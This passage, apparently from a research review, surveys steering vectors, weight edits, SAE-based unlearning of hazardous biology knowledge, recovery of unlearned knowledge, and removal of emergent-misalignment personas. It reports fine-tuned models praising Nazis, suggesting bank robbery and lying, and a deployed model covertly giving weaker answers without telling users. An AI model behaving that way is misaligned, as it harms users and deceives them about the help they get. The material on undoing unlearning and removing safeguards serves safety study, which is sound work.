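Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested this explanation in *Steering LLMs?* using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag posts by topic. For each SAE feature, they measured the share of each post's tokens that activated it and checked how well this share predicted the post's tags. They dropped features that seemed unlikely to influence the output, kept up to 50 of the best matches and tuned the steering strength for each.

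With these features, SAE steering scored close to AxBench's result for LoRA fine-tuning, but still below prompting. The way features were described had caused a large part of SAE steering's earlier poor performance. However, Jørgensen and Hansen kept only topics for which they had found a good feature, while AxBench used a fixed list of concepts. Their result shows that some SAE features steer well, but it doesn't show that an SAE will contain a good feature for whatever a developer wants to change.

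They also argue that prompting is unusually hard to beat because chat models are trained to follow instructions. This reason matters little to a developer who just wants the best result, but more when someone else can change the prompt or when the unwanted behaviour is itself obedience to a harmful instruction. A lasting change to the model would help in those cases, and in 2026 researchers began turning the comparisons used to build steering vectors into weight edits.

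### From steering vectors to weight edits

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, use a steering vector to decide which parts of a model to change and by how much. They compute a separate vector v for the attention block and the feed-forward block in each layer. Each attention head and each feed-forward neuron then gets its own rank-one edit:

ΔW = λ v̂ k̂ᵀ

Here W is the component's output matrix, v̂ is v scaled to length 1, and k̂ is Wᵀv scaled to length 1. The edit changes the output only along v̂. Because of k̂, the change is largest for inputs whose output along v was already large.

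Projection has the same form. Deleting v̂ from the output of W, as in the arithmetic at the start, is the edit with λ = −‖Wᵀv̂‖. Projection applies this to every matrix, whereas Steer2Edit chooses λ for each component. It first measures how closely the component's output on an average input μ points along v:

g = cos(v, Wμ)

It then sets

λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

The developer chooses ρ, which limits the overall size of the edits, and α, which controls how many components stay unchanged. With ρ = 1 and α = 0.2, a component with g = 0.6 gets λ = 0.5, so the edit strengthens its contribution. A component with g = −0.4 works against the behaviour and gets λ = −0.25. One with g = 0.1 falls below the threshold and stays unchanged.

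Sun and colleagues compared Steer2Edit with three ways of steering at run time. At equal accuracy on unrelated tasks, Steer2Edit beat the best of them by 17.2% on refusing harmful requests, 9.8% on preferring true answers and 12.2% on shortening the model's reasoning. One steering method did about as well on refusals in a Mistral model, though.

The edits for refusal and truthfulness mainly changed a few attention heads, while those for shorter reasoning changed feed-forward neurons across many layers. This may explain why steering at a single layer barely shortened the reasoning. The experiments measured behaviour and accuracy after the edit, so they do not show how easily further training could reverse it. Sun and colleagues warn that the same method could remove a model's safeguards.

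In October 2026, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, edited models to stop them lying on request. Their method uses the same kind of comparison as a steering vector but never computes a direction. They gave a model general-knowledge questions or simple statements, once with an instruction to answer falsely and once with an instruction to answer truthfully. For each input to a weight matrix, they measured the average activity under the two instructions, nF and nT, and calculated

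c = 0.27 nF − 0.73 nT

This is positive only if the input is more than about 2.7 times as active under the instruction to answer falsely. Activities of 6 and 2 give 0.16, while 5 and 2 give −0.11. The researchers multiplied each weight's size by the c of its input and selected the top 4% of weights in each matrix. They then shrank these weights, deleted them or reversed their signs, whichever worked best on validation questions.

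The test covered five models with up to 8 billion parameters and used LIARS' BENCH, which includes system prompts instructing a model to deceive the user. The unedited models answered honestly 63.0% of the time on average, and the edited models did so 84.9% of the time. Steering raised the average to 78.7%, and adding an instruction to be honest raised it to 77.4%. The edit's lead over the best alternative was statistically clear in three of the five models.

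The edit lowered MMLU accuracy by 3.4 points on average, compared with 1.8 for steering and 1.3 for the honesty prompt. The drop from editing ranged from 0.7 points in a Qwen model to 8.4 in Llama-3.1-8B. The edited models also became worse at following precise formatting instructions, losing 6.2 points on average and 12 in Phi-4-mini. When Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues allowed only edits that lowered MMLU accuracy by at most 5 points on validation questions, the edit still outperformed the other methods on average.

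Another drawback came from the edit's target, because people often have good reasons to ask for false statements, for example in fiction or role-play. The edit reduced compliance with such requests by 8 to 29 points in four models, usually because the model corrected the false statement instead of writing it.

Further tests showed that the edit had not made the models honest in general. Edits built from requests for fictional or mistaken answers reduced lying more than edits built from direct orders to lie. The selected weights therefore seem to respond to an instruction to say something false, whatever the reason. When a question gave the models a reason to lie but did not tell them to, the edit hardly changed their answers.

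Conversations that already contained a false answer were also a problem. In a separate test on multi-turn conversations, the edit made two models much more honest and two slightly less honest. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues take the multi-turn results as a sign that the edit bypasses the ability to lie rather than removing it. This makes the edit a case of suppression, even though it changes the weights. Deleting an instruction from the prompt cannot undo it, but a different kind of conversation can still bring the lying back.

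### A safeguard in Claude Fable 5

In the experiments so far, lost ability was a side effect. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that reduced ability on purpose. When a user asked for help building frontier language models, such as designing the systems that train them, the model would still answer, but less effectively and without telling the user. Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might not have adequate safety measures. It estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, Fortune (2026) reported.

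The blogger Willison (2026) quotes the original system card, the document that describes the model and its safety tests. The card lists "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning" as methods for limiting the model. In the revised card, Anthropic (2026) confirms that the first version modified the model's capabilities at run time but does not name the methods, so it is unclear how much of the intervention was steering.

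Early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model. According to Anthropic, the version it launched did not increase apparent distress compared with the model without the safeguard.

Users objected that they could not tell whether a poor answer came from the safeguard. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives one argument for secrecy: automated attacks often try many prompts to see which ones a safeguard blocks, and a silent safeguard doesn't reveal this. But secrecy also prevents ordinary users from noticing and reporting mistakes, and such reports had helped Anthropic improve its earlier safeguards.

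Willison recorded that Anthropic apologised and replaced the safeguard within days. In Anthropic's own apps, flagged requests now go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. Developers who use the API get a refusal with a stated reason unless they have set up a fallback.

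## Unlearning hazardous biology with sparse autoencoder features

The Claude Fable 5 safeguard made the model less helpful to some users without removing the abilities behind that help. Machine unlearning goes further and tries to remove chosen knowledge from a model while keeping the rest. Developers want this for dangerous material that a model picked up in training, such as methods for making a virus spread more easily. Retraining the model without that material is too expensive, and training it to refuse leaves it open to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around its safety training.

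Sparse autoencoders seemed well suited to unlearning because a person can check what a feature responds to before suppressing it. In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried suppressing features in two small Google chat models, gemma-2b-it and the newer gemma-2-2b-it.

### Choosing and clamping biology features

Farrell and colleagues tested gemma-2b-it on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. Its 1,273 multiple-choice questions, on subjects such as genetics and virology, serve as a stand-in for knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon. The model got 44% right, where guessing among four options would give 25%. To exclude lucky guesses, the researchers put each question's options in all 24 possible orders and kept only the 172 questions that the model got right every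 time.

They selected and suppressed features in four steps:

1. Run the model on a "forget" collection of texts related to bioweapons and a "retain" collection from Wikipedia, and record how often each SAE feature activates on each.
2. Discard every feature that activates on more than a small share of the retain tokens, for example 1%.
3. Rank the remaining features by how often they activate on the forget texts, and take the top 10, 20 or 50.
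4. While the model runs, set each chosen feature to a fixed negative value wherever it activates, and leave it alone everywhere else.

Because of the condition in the last step, the clamp has no effect on text where the feature is inactive, whereas the refusal clamps that O'Brien and colleagues tested acted on every token.

A feature in gemma-2b-it that activates on text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation shows why the value has to be negative. On a WMDP-Bio question about why captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats that live close to people, the unmodified model gave the right answer a probability above 0.99. Setting the feature to zero made no noticeable difference, and setting it to −5 made very little. The right answer's probability began to fall between −10 and −15, and at about −20 the model gave a wrong answer a probability above 0.99. Accuracy on unrelated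 subjects did not drop at any value down to −30.

Farrell and colleagues do not explain why setting the feature to zero fails, but it may change the activation too little. If the feature has strength 5 on some token, setting it to zero moves the activation 5 units along the feature's direction and leaves all other biology-related information in place. Setting it to −20, which works, moves the activation 25 units, 20 more than removing the feature requires.

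A confident wrong answer is also different from ignorance. A model that had lost the fact would guess, and would be right in about 6 of the 24 orders of the answer choices. With the clamp on, the model was right in 5, which fits guessing, but for other features and questions it was wrong in anywhere from 2 to 24. Farrell and colleagues could not tell whether their clamps destroyed information or replaced it with something false.

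### Comparison with RMU

The team that built WMDP also proposed a way to unlearn its contents, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). RMU fine-tunes the model and uses no SAE. As *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) explains, it picks a random direction u before training and pushes the activations on forget texts towards a fixed multiple of it. On retain texts it holds the activations close to those of the original model. In simplified form, the loss is

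L = ‖h(forget) − cu‖² + α‖h(retain) − h₀(retain)‖²

where h is the activation in the model under training, h₀ is the activation in the original model, c sets how far the forget activations move, and α sets how strongly training protects everything else. RMU does not look for the place where the model stores its knowledge of biology. It makes the activations on hazardous text useless to later layers. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, describes this as flooding the residual stream with "junk". Clearing the junk brought back much of the hazardous knowledge but not all of it, so RMU also has some deeper effect.

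On gemma-2-2b-it, SAE clamps and RMU reduced WMDP-Bio accuracy by similar amounts. The clamps did more damage to answers on unrelated subjects, such as geography and US history, but seemed to disturb predictions on ordinary web text less. Farrell and colleagues concluded that SAE unlearning had side effects similar to or larger than RMU's.

They also tested whether their clamps worked as crudely as RMU. The SAE's encoder might only detect biology, after which any large vector would disrupt the model. They kept the encoder as the detector but replaced the biology features' directions with those of randomly chosen features. In gemma-2-2b-it this made the unlearning much weaker, so the biology directions mattered. In gemma-2b-it the random directions worked just as well, so the biology features only determined when to disrupt the model.

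Farrell and colleagues suggested that wider SAEs, with more and narrower features, might do better. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, tested this on four models that they had first trained on invented author biographies. They divided the rise in loss on the biographies to forget by the rise on those to keep. Expanding the SAE from about 4,000 to 64,000 features raised this ratio from 3.1 to 6.1 in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and from 1.1 to 5.5 in GPT-2 Large. In GPT-2 Small the ratio fell slightly, from 2.3 to 2.0. A wider SAE can reduce side effects, at least in the larger of these models. But the suppression works only while the SAE is running, and Hatua and colleagues warn against presenting it as certified deletion.

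### CRISP: training the model to keep features quiet

*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) trained the suppression into the model's weights, which prevents users from simply leaving it out. For biology, the target texts were abstracts on expert-level virology and the retain texts covered general biology, so the method had to separate two closely related subjects.

CRISP first uses two measures to select features. One is the number of target tokens that activate a feature minus the number of retain tokens that do. The other is the feature's total activation strength on the target texts divided by its total on the retain texts. For example, a feature that activates on 900 target tokens and 200 retain tokens, with total strengths of 2,700 and 300, has a difference of 700 and a ratio of 9. CRISP takes the features with the largest differences and drops those whose ratio is below a threshold,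 which excludes features that are common in all biology writing.

It then fine-tunes the model with LoRA on a weighted sum of three losses:

- The unlearning loss is the average strength of the chosen features on target texts, plus a multiple of the average strength of all features.
- The retention loss is the squared distance between the new and original activations on retain texts.
- The coherence loss is the same distance at the final layer, on a few sentences about the target subject. It keeps the model able to write fluently about biology.

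The SAE is needed only during training. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. The first three columns show the percentage of correct answers. A language model graded fluency from 0 to 2 on biology prompts.

| Llama-3.1-8B | WMDP-Bio | Harmless biology | MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.3 | 76.8 | 61.2 | 1.24 |
| RMU | 34.5 | 67.8 | 59.5 | 0.56 |
| CRISP | 30.9 | 74.1 | 60.3 | 0.77 |

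In the Llama model, CRISP brought WMDP-Bio accuracy closer to chance than RMU did and lowered the score on harmless biology by 2.7 points, compared with 9.1 for RMU. In Gemma-2-2B, RMU reduced WMDP-Bio accuracy to 27.8%, slightly below CRISP's 29.7%, but it lowered the harmless biology score by 6.5 points, compared with less than one for CRISP. CRISP also preserved fluency better than RMU, but the Llama model still lost more than a third of its original fluency score.

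The WMDP-Bio test questions are a held-out measure of behaviour, because Ashuach and colleagues trained the model on abstracts and chose settings using separate questions. CRISP trains the model to lower the strengths of the features, so those strengths are not held out. Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that some information may remain and name resistance to deliberate extraction as an open question.

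### PISCES: rewriting feed-forward vectors

Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, introduced PISCES, which changes the weights directly, without fine-tuning. Like ROME, it treats the feed-forward blocks as the model's memory. The output of such a block is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

The input determines the weights aᵢ, while the vectors vᵢ are rows of a parameter matrix. An SAE trained on the block's outputs can therefore also split each vᵢ into features. PISCES does this in four steps:

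1. Find the features that stand for the concept. For each feature, compute which words its direction makes more or less likely, and keep the features where words about the concept dominate. A person then checks the selection.
2. Pass every vector vᵢ through the SAE's encoder and find the largest strength m̂ that each chosen feature reaches in any of them.
3. Select the vectors in which a chosen feature has at least a set fraction of m̂, and change that feature's strength to −μm̂, where μ controls the force of the edit.
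4. Turn the changed features back into a vector with the decoder, and put it in the place of the old vᵢ.

PISCES edits only some vectors so that the SAE's reconstruction errors don't build up. Like Farrell and colleagues' clamps, it uses negative values instead of zero.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased eleven concepts, among them golf, uranium and Harry Potter, and asked open questions about each instead of using WMDP. They then tested relearning by fine-tuning each edited model on text about the concept, after removing every passage that contained an answer to the test questions. All figures in the table are percentages of the unedited model's score.

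| Model and method | Target concept | Similar topics | MMLU | Target after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |

In Llama, PISCES and RMU performed almost equally well before the relearning test. After it, the RMU model had recovered nearly all of its accuracy and the PISCES model about two thirds. In Gemma, MEMIT resisted relearning as well as PISCES did, but it also destroyed much of the model's other knowledge. Even in the best result, some further training on text that does not contain the answers can restore accuracy to half its original level.

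PISCES also depends on which features the SAE learned. It worked best for concepts with clear features of their own, such as golf and baseball, and less well for uranium, which had none.

### What the model could still do

A model can score low on a benchmark for reasons that have little to do with lost knowledge. In *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, Seo and Kim (2026) fine-tuned LLaDA-8B to suppress 64 SAE directions at each of three layers. LLaDA-8B writes by filling in masked words over several rounds. Its accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell from 43.0% to 26.8%, close to chance. Suppressing random directions lowered it only to 32.4%, so the choice of features did matter. But when Seo and Kim asked for written answers to 100 cybersecurity prompts, the model returned nothing for 91 of them, and for 90 after the random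 suppression, so much of the apparent forgetting was a breakdown in its ability to answer.

A model can also lose the ability to produce something that it still understands. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (2026) tested production and comprehension separately in Gemma 3, a later Google model. Suppressing a single French-specific feature stopped the model from producing French but left its comprehension of French and its MMLU results intact. The paper concludes that such interventions bias a model's output without changing its knowledge. The two abilities may be unusually easy to separate for language, since a model can work out what a text means before selecting the language of its reply. They are harder to separate for facts about viruses, so biology needs separate tests.

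Cui, Shen and Yang (*SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, June 2026) clamped biology features much as Farrell and colleagues had done and collected 91 cases in which the clamp turned a right WMDP-Bio answer into a wrong one. Each case is one question with its options in one particular order, so several cases can come from the same question. Cui and colleagues restored the right answer in 90 of the 91 cases without turning off the clamp or changing the values of the clamped features.

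The result shows that the clamp blocked one route to the answers but left others open. It also shows that the SAE could not be used to check an edit made with its own features, because the clamped features had the same readings whether the model gave the wrong answer or the right one. The result does not measure how much an outsider could learn from the model, because restoring the answers required full access to the model's internals, and Cui and colleagues already knew which answers they wanted to restore.

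The other routes seem to run mainly through the part of the activation that the SAE does not explain. Call this remainder r:

h = ĥ + r

Clamping changes features inside the reconstruction ĥ and usually leaves the reconstruction error r unchanged. In separate experiments on refusal, Cui and colleagues found that r carried most of the recovered behaviour and the unclamped features carried less. They did not report the same breakdown for biology.

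*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) points out that r is invisible to any manipulation of features. The paper measures how much of the activation an SAE captures with

fidelity = 1 − ‖h − ĥ‖ / ‖h‖

If h has length 10 and r has length 2, the fidelity is 0.8, and no choice of features can control r. CRISP has a similar gap because its unlearning loss lowers the strengths of features on hazardous text but does not penalise information in r about the same subject.

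### Relearning tests

A relearning test does not depend on an SAE. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. Take the year in which the World Health Organization was founded, 1948. If the true year had been 1949, the weights after successful unlearning should look no different. In the language of information theory, the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer should be zero:

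I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where θ stands for the original weights, U for the unlearning process and Y for the answer.

Nobody can compute this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it. They collect facts that do not help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and unlearn all of them. They then retrain the model on four fifths of the facts and test it on the remaining fifth. Because the facts are independent, the retraining cannot teach the model the test answers, and any that return must have survived the unlearning. The score is

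recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

At least 88% of the accuracy on knowledge from a model's original training came back after unlearning with every method tested, including RMU. The comparison covers only unlearning that left the model's other abilities largely intact. Researchers use a similar test to see whether a misaligned persona re-forms after its removal.

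Deeb and Roger also found signs that facts added by fine-tuning are harder to recover than facts from the original training. Experiments that teach a model invented facts and then remove them, as Hatua and colleagues did with their biographies, may therefore make unlearning look more robust than it is.

An older form of the test measures how much training it takes to bring the knowledge back. Deeb and Roger object that this measurement means little without a baseline for how much training a model without the knowledge would need. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) supplies such a baseline for small models that play chess. Models that had never learned a particular skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to acquire it as models that had learned it and then lost it through unlearning or a change in their training data. The two groups were matched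 on starting performance, so the models that had lost the skill had kept something that their performance did not show.

Slow relearning is weaker evidence that knowledge has been removed, because suppressed knowledge can also be slow to return. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), networks learned an artificial grammar, and fine-tuning then suppressed some of its rules. Relearning the simplest rules took longer than learning them from scratch, because the new training first had to undo the suppression.

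Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, raise the opposite problem, that some tests add substantial new information to the model, so apparent recovery may be new learning. Deeb and Roger's independent facts are meant to rule this out, but other tests are more vulnerable to it. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, studied image classifiers that had unlearned one class, such as birds. They copied the strengths of the class's SAE features from the original classifier into the unlearned one, amplifying the difference tenfold. Most of the 12 unlearning methods failed this test, because the classifier recognised birds again. But the same procedure also raised the bird accuracy of a classifier they had retrained without any bird pictures, from 0% to as much as 99.6%.

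Jang and colleagues conclude that the retrained classifier had kept bird features from its earlier, general training. The copied values may also have supplied some of the missing information, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because a method that resets layers of the network stayed at 0% under the same test.

### Features that share a direction

*Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) uses a toy model to show how a network can suppress a feature without losing it. The network compresses 16 input features into four numbers and then reconstructs them, so features must share directions, as the superposition hypothesis proposes for language models. In the main experiments, features A and B point in opposite directions along one axis, so projecting out B's direction also removes A.

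Training can suppress B's output without harming A by changing only how the network reads the axis. Suppose that B's output is ReLU(s + b), where the score s is 0.6 when B is present and −0.6 when A is present. With the offset b at −1, the output is zero in both cases, so B appears to be gone. With b back at zero, the output is 0.6 when B is present and still zero when A is present, because the four hidden numbers contained the information throughout.

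In 100 such networks, Samanta and colleagues trained B's output towards zero with the encoder fixed, then restored the single offset. They measured the chance that an input with B scores higher than one without it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. This chance was 0.505 after suppression and 0.815 after the repair. The recovery was partial, as the repaired networks detected only 35.5% of inputs with B at a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

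Samanta and colleagues point out that holding the encoder fixed guarantees that the information stays. When they let the encoder train at the same rate as the rest of the network, restoring the offset achieved nothing (0.501), and the score of a linear probe on the hidden activations fell from 0.867 to 0.511. More flexible classifiers could still detect some trace of B. A run-time SAE clamp resembles the fixed encoder because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. CRISP changes the weights and could weaken the representation too, but only a test like Deeb and Roger's can show whether it does.

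### When suppression may be enough

Farrell and colleagues accept that the knowledge remains in the weights after their clamps, but argue that a clamp may still be useful when people can reach the model only through an API, a service that accepts prompts and returns answers. These users cannot switch off the clamp, retrain the model, or intervene in its activations as Cui and colleagues did. For a developer who offers only API access, the recovery results matter less than whether some prompt can get around the clamp.

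The evidence is mixed on whether prompts can recover unlearned information. Deeb and Roger cite hand-written jailbreaks that extracted hazardous information from RMU models, even though RMU had held up against many automated attacks. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found in preliminary tests that adversarial prompts had a negligible effect on the methods they compared, so they left such prompts out of their main evaluation.

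The reply does not apply if a developer publishes a model's weights or someone steals them. It is also weaker when a company lets customers fine-tune a model through its API, because they can then do some of the retraining that restored most of the lost accuracy in Deeb and Roger's experiments.

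## Removing a misaligned persona after training

Besides bringing back unlearned knowledge, fine-tuning can make a model misbehave in ways that have little to do with the training data. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The users had not asked for security flaws, and the answers did not mention them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model also praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

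The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and 6% of the time on a wider set of 48. In two control experiments, the model did not become broadly misaligned when it was fine-tuned on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a security course. Since the code was the same in the second control, the misalignment seemed to depend on the intent that the examples implied.

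### A toxic persona feature

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When they asked a GPT-4o model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, then looked for the internal change behind this behaviour by comparing SAE features before and after fine-tuning:

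1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 test questions and recorded the average strength of each of the SAE's 2.1 million features.
2. They ranked the features by how much fine-tuning had strengthened them and kept about 1,000.
3. They added each feature's direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o and kept the ten features that most increased misalignment.
4. They read the texts that activated these ten features most strongly.

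The most influential feature activates on quotes from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask a chatbot to play a role. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. In both cases, the researchers limited the steering strength so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent. Several of the other nine features activate on sarcasm.

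These features suggest how training on bad advice about one subject could make a model misbehave on others. A model learns to imitate many characters, including villains, from the text it first trains on. A villain is more likely to give bad car advice, so strengthening that persona helps the model fit the new examples, but a villain also behaves badly on other subjects. Some reasoning models that the researchers had rewarded for wrong answers mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

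One weakness of the search is that the same 44 questions were used to find the features and to measure the effect of steering. However, a search that used only the fine-tuning data still placed the toxic persona feature among the 100 that had strengthened most. The result also holds beyond GPT-4o. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared features in four models with public weights. Steering single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and returned misaligned models to nearly their original rates of misalignment.

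Wang and colleagues also tested whether the toxic persona feature could give early warning of misalignment. They varied the share of bad examples in datasets of 6,000 examples. In the behavioural test, misaligned answers appeared only when the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code, but the feature was already noticeably stronger at 5%.

Persona readings do not always give such a warning. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, fine-tuned a Qwen model on false statements with no harmful content. In mathematics, misaligned answers rose from 4% to over 60% as the training answers became more obviously wrong. They also taught the model false versions of 12 news facts, either by telling it to assert the false version or by describing a world in which that version was true. Telling it to assert the false version caused more misalignment for 11 of the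 12 facts. Before training, the two kinds of data had similar readings on persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits, so the readings did not predict which kind would cause more misalignment.

Very little training restored good behaviour in GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues took a model that had been fine-tuned on insecure code and fine-tuned it again on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers counted as misaligned. The same number of steps on correct health advice reduced the share to 0.5%, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Training on a different subject may therefore have stopped the bad behaviour from spreading to other subjects without removing the tendency to write insecure code.

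Wang and colleagues call this an easy case. They already knew what misbehaviour to look for, a language model could recognise it, and the fine-tuning that caused it was short.

### A persona that exists before fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues found their feature by comparing an aligned model with misaligned ones. Nadaf instead looked for a misaligned persona in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct without first fine-tuning it on bad data. The model has 48 layers and a 5,120-dimensional residual stream.

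The model first wrote an answer to a question. It then read that answer twice, once after a prompt that described the writer as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the writer as careful. The words of the answer were identical, so the difference in activations reflected the description of the writer. Nadaf repeated this with 12 pairs of descriptions in each of four subjects (medicine, finance, sports and programming) and extracted the four main directions of difference for each. Four such directions define a subspace. The overlap between the subspaces of two subjects is

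overlap = ‖UᵀV‖² / 4

where the columns of U and V are the two sets of directions. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and about 4/5,120, or 0.0008, for random ones. The average across the four subjects was 0.513, so the model represents a reckless doctor and a reckless programmer in similar ways. Writing style explains only a small part of this, since about 82% of the shared persona subspace lay outside a subspace that Nadaf built from differences in style.

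Nadaf next fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice while projecting the persona (up to four directions per layer) out of the activations at layers 18, 24 and 30. The projection acted on every token throughout training, so the model could not use the persona at those layers to fit the bad advice. Nadaf then turned the projection off and tested what the weights had learned. A larger Qwen model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

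The table compares this intervention with two others that Nadaf tested. All figures are percentages of misaligned answers to questions outside finance.

| What Nadaf projected the persona out of | Without projection | With projection | With a random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, throughout fine-tuning | 27.7 | 0.0 | 27.5 |
| Weight updates, throughout fine-tuning | 26.7 | 26.6 | Not tested |
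| Activations of a finished misaligned model | 27.9 | 17.7 | 28.2 |

Projecting the persona out of the activations during fine-tuning completely prevented broad misalignment. The misalignment rate was 0.02% after a second pass through the data, and zero when Nadaf used reckless advice about extreme sports instead. But the projection also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour. The share of reckless answers to finance questions fell from 90% to zero, although Nadaf had aimed for a drop of no more than five points.

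Losing the narrow behaviour, reckless financial advice, does little harm in this experiment, but it leaves open what the projection removed. Recklessness in finance may be part of the persona, or the model may have lost the ability to represent bad characters at all, which would also affect fiction. Nadaf did not test whether the model could still portray such characters. A model fine-tuned on harmless data under the same projection kept its trained behaviour, but this result is not very informative because the measure was again an alignment score, which any well-behaved model would pass.

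The random subspace is also an imperfect control. It has the same number of directions, but the model's activations are much larger along the persona directions than along random ones, so removing some other heavily used subspace might also have prevented misalignment. One candidate is the direction for the model's normal assistant character, which overlaps with the persona. But when Nadaf removed only the part of the persona independent of this direction, the misalignment rate still fell to zero.

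Adding the persona vector to the original model caused broad misalignment without any fine-tuning. As the vector's length grew from 10% to 30% of the typical length of an activation, the share of misaligned answers rose from zero to 45%, while a random vector of the same length produced none. Longer persona vectors made most answers incoherent.

Nadaf interprets the results to mean that the model uses bad training examples to infer what kind of person is writing, then applies that inference to every subject. The gradients give this interpretation some support. The first training step on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on the same code with an educational reason. But the difference was only about 7% of the push common to both, and a first step on harmless chat pushed the model towards misaligned answers more strongly than either.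 After full training, the insecure-code models were no more misaligned than the educational ones.

### Editing a model that is already misaligned

Developers often discover a problem only after training, when it is too late to keep the persona out. In Nadaf's experiment, projecting the persona out of a finished misaligned model at run time removed about 36% of the misalignment (95% confidence interval 17% to 52%). The effect may have been partial because fine-tuning created other routes to the same behaviour, or because projection at run time is weaker than keeping the persona out during training. The experiment does not show which explanation is right.

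In a separate experiment on a larger Qwen model, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) also found a partial effect, reported in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. Removing a misaligned model's own persona direction at run time reduced broad misalignment from about 21% to about 10%, while removing a random direction left it near 22%.

A more selective run-time method may work better. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, extracted an honesty direction v from an aligned model, along with a threshold m that separates honest from dishonest activations. If a token's reading along v falls below m, one of their methods raises it to a target s:

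h′ = h + (s − h · v)v

With a threshold of 2 and a target of 5, this method raises a token's reading from 1 to 5 but leaves a reading of 3 unchanged. It leaves normal tokens alone, and it preserved the models' abilities better than adding the same vector to every token. Herbster and colleagues report that it restored honesty in an emergently misaligned model, though dishonesty is only one of the problems in such models.

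A weight edit would outlast such run-time corrections, so Nadaf tried three, each of which built the projection into the weights. Nadaf measured the results without generating any answers, using the model's relative preference for a misaligned answer over an aligned one:

margin = log P(misaligned answer) − log P(aligned answer)

If the two log-probabilities are −200 and −120, the margin is −80, which is close to the original model's average. Fine-tuning on bad advice raised the margin by about 30. The edits had much smaller effects:

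- **Deleting the disposition but keeping the skill.** Nadaf extracted a direction for being a misaligned assistant, removed the part it shared with the ability to quote villains, and deleted the rest from the original model. The margin fell by 0.23. A similar margin for the ability to write bad characters fell by 0.46, so the edit did not single out the disposition.
- **Subtracting the persona from the fine-tuning.** Nadaf took three published misaligned models and deleted the persona from the weight changes that fine-tuning had made. This lowered the margin by 0.03 to 0.15. The persona accounted for only about 0.3% of the size of those changes, so there was little to subtract.
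- **Deleting the persona from the original weights.** Nadaf edited six matrices at layers 18, 24 and 30 of the original model, then tested whether the persona was gone or only hidden.

### Removed or hidden?

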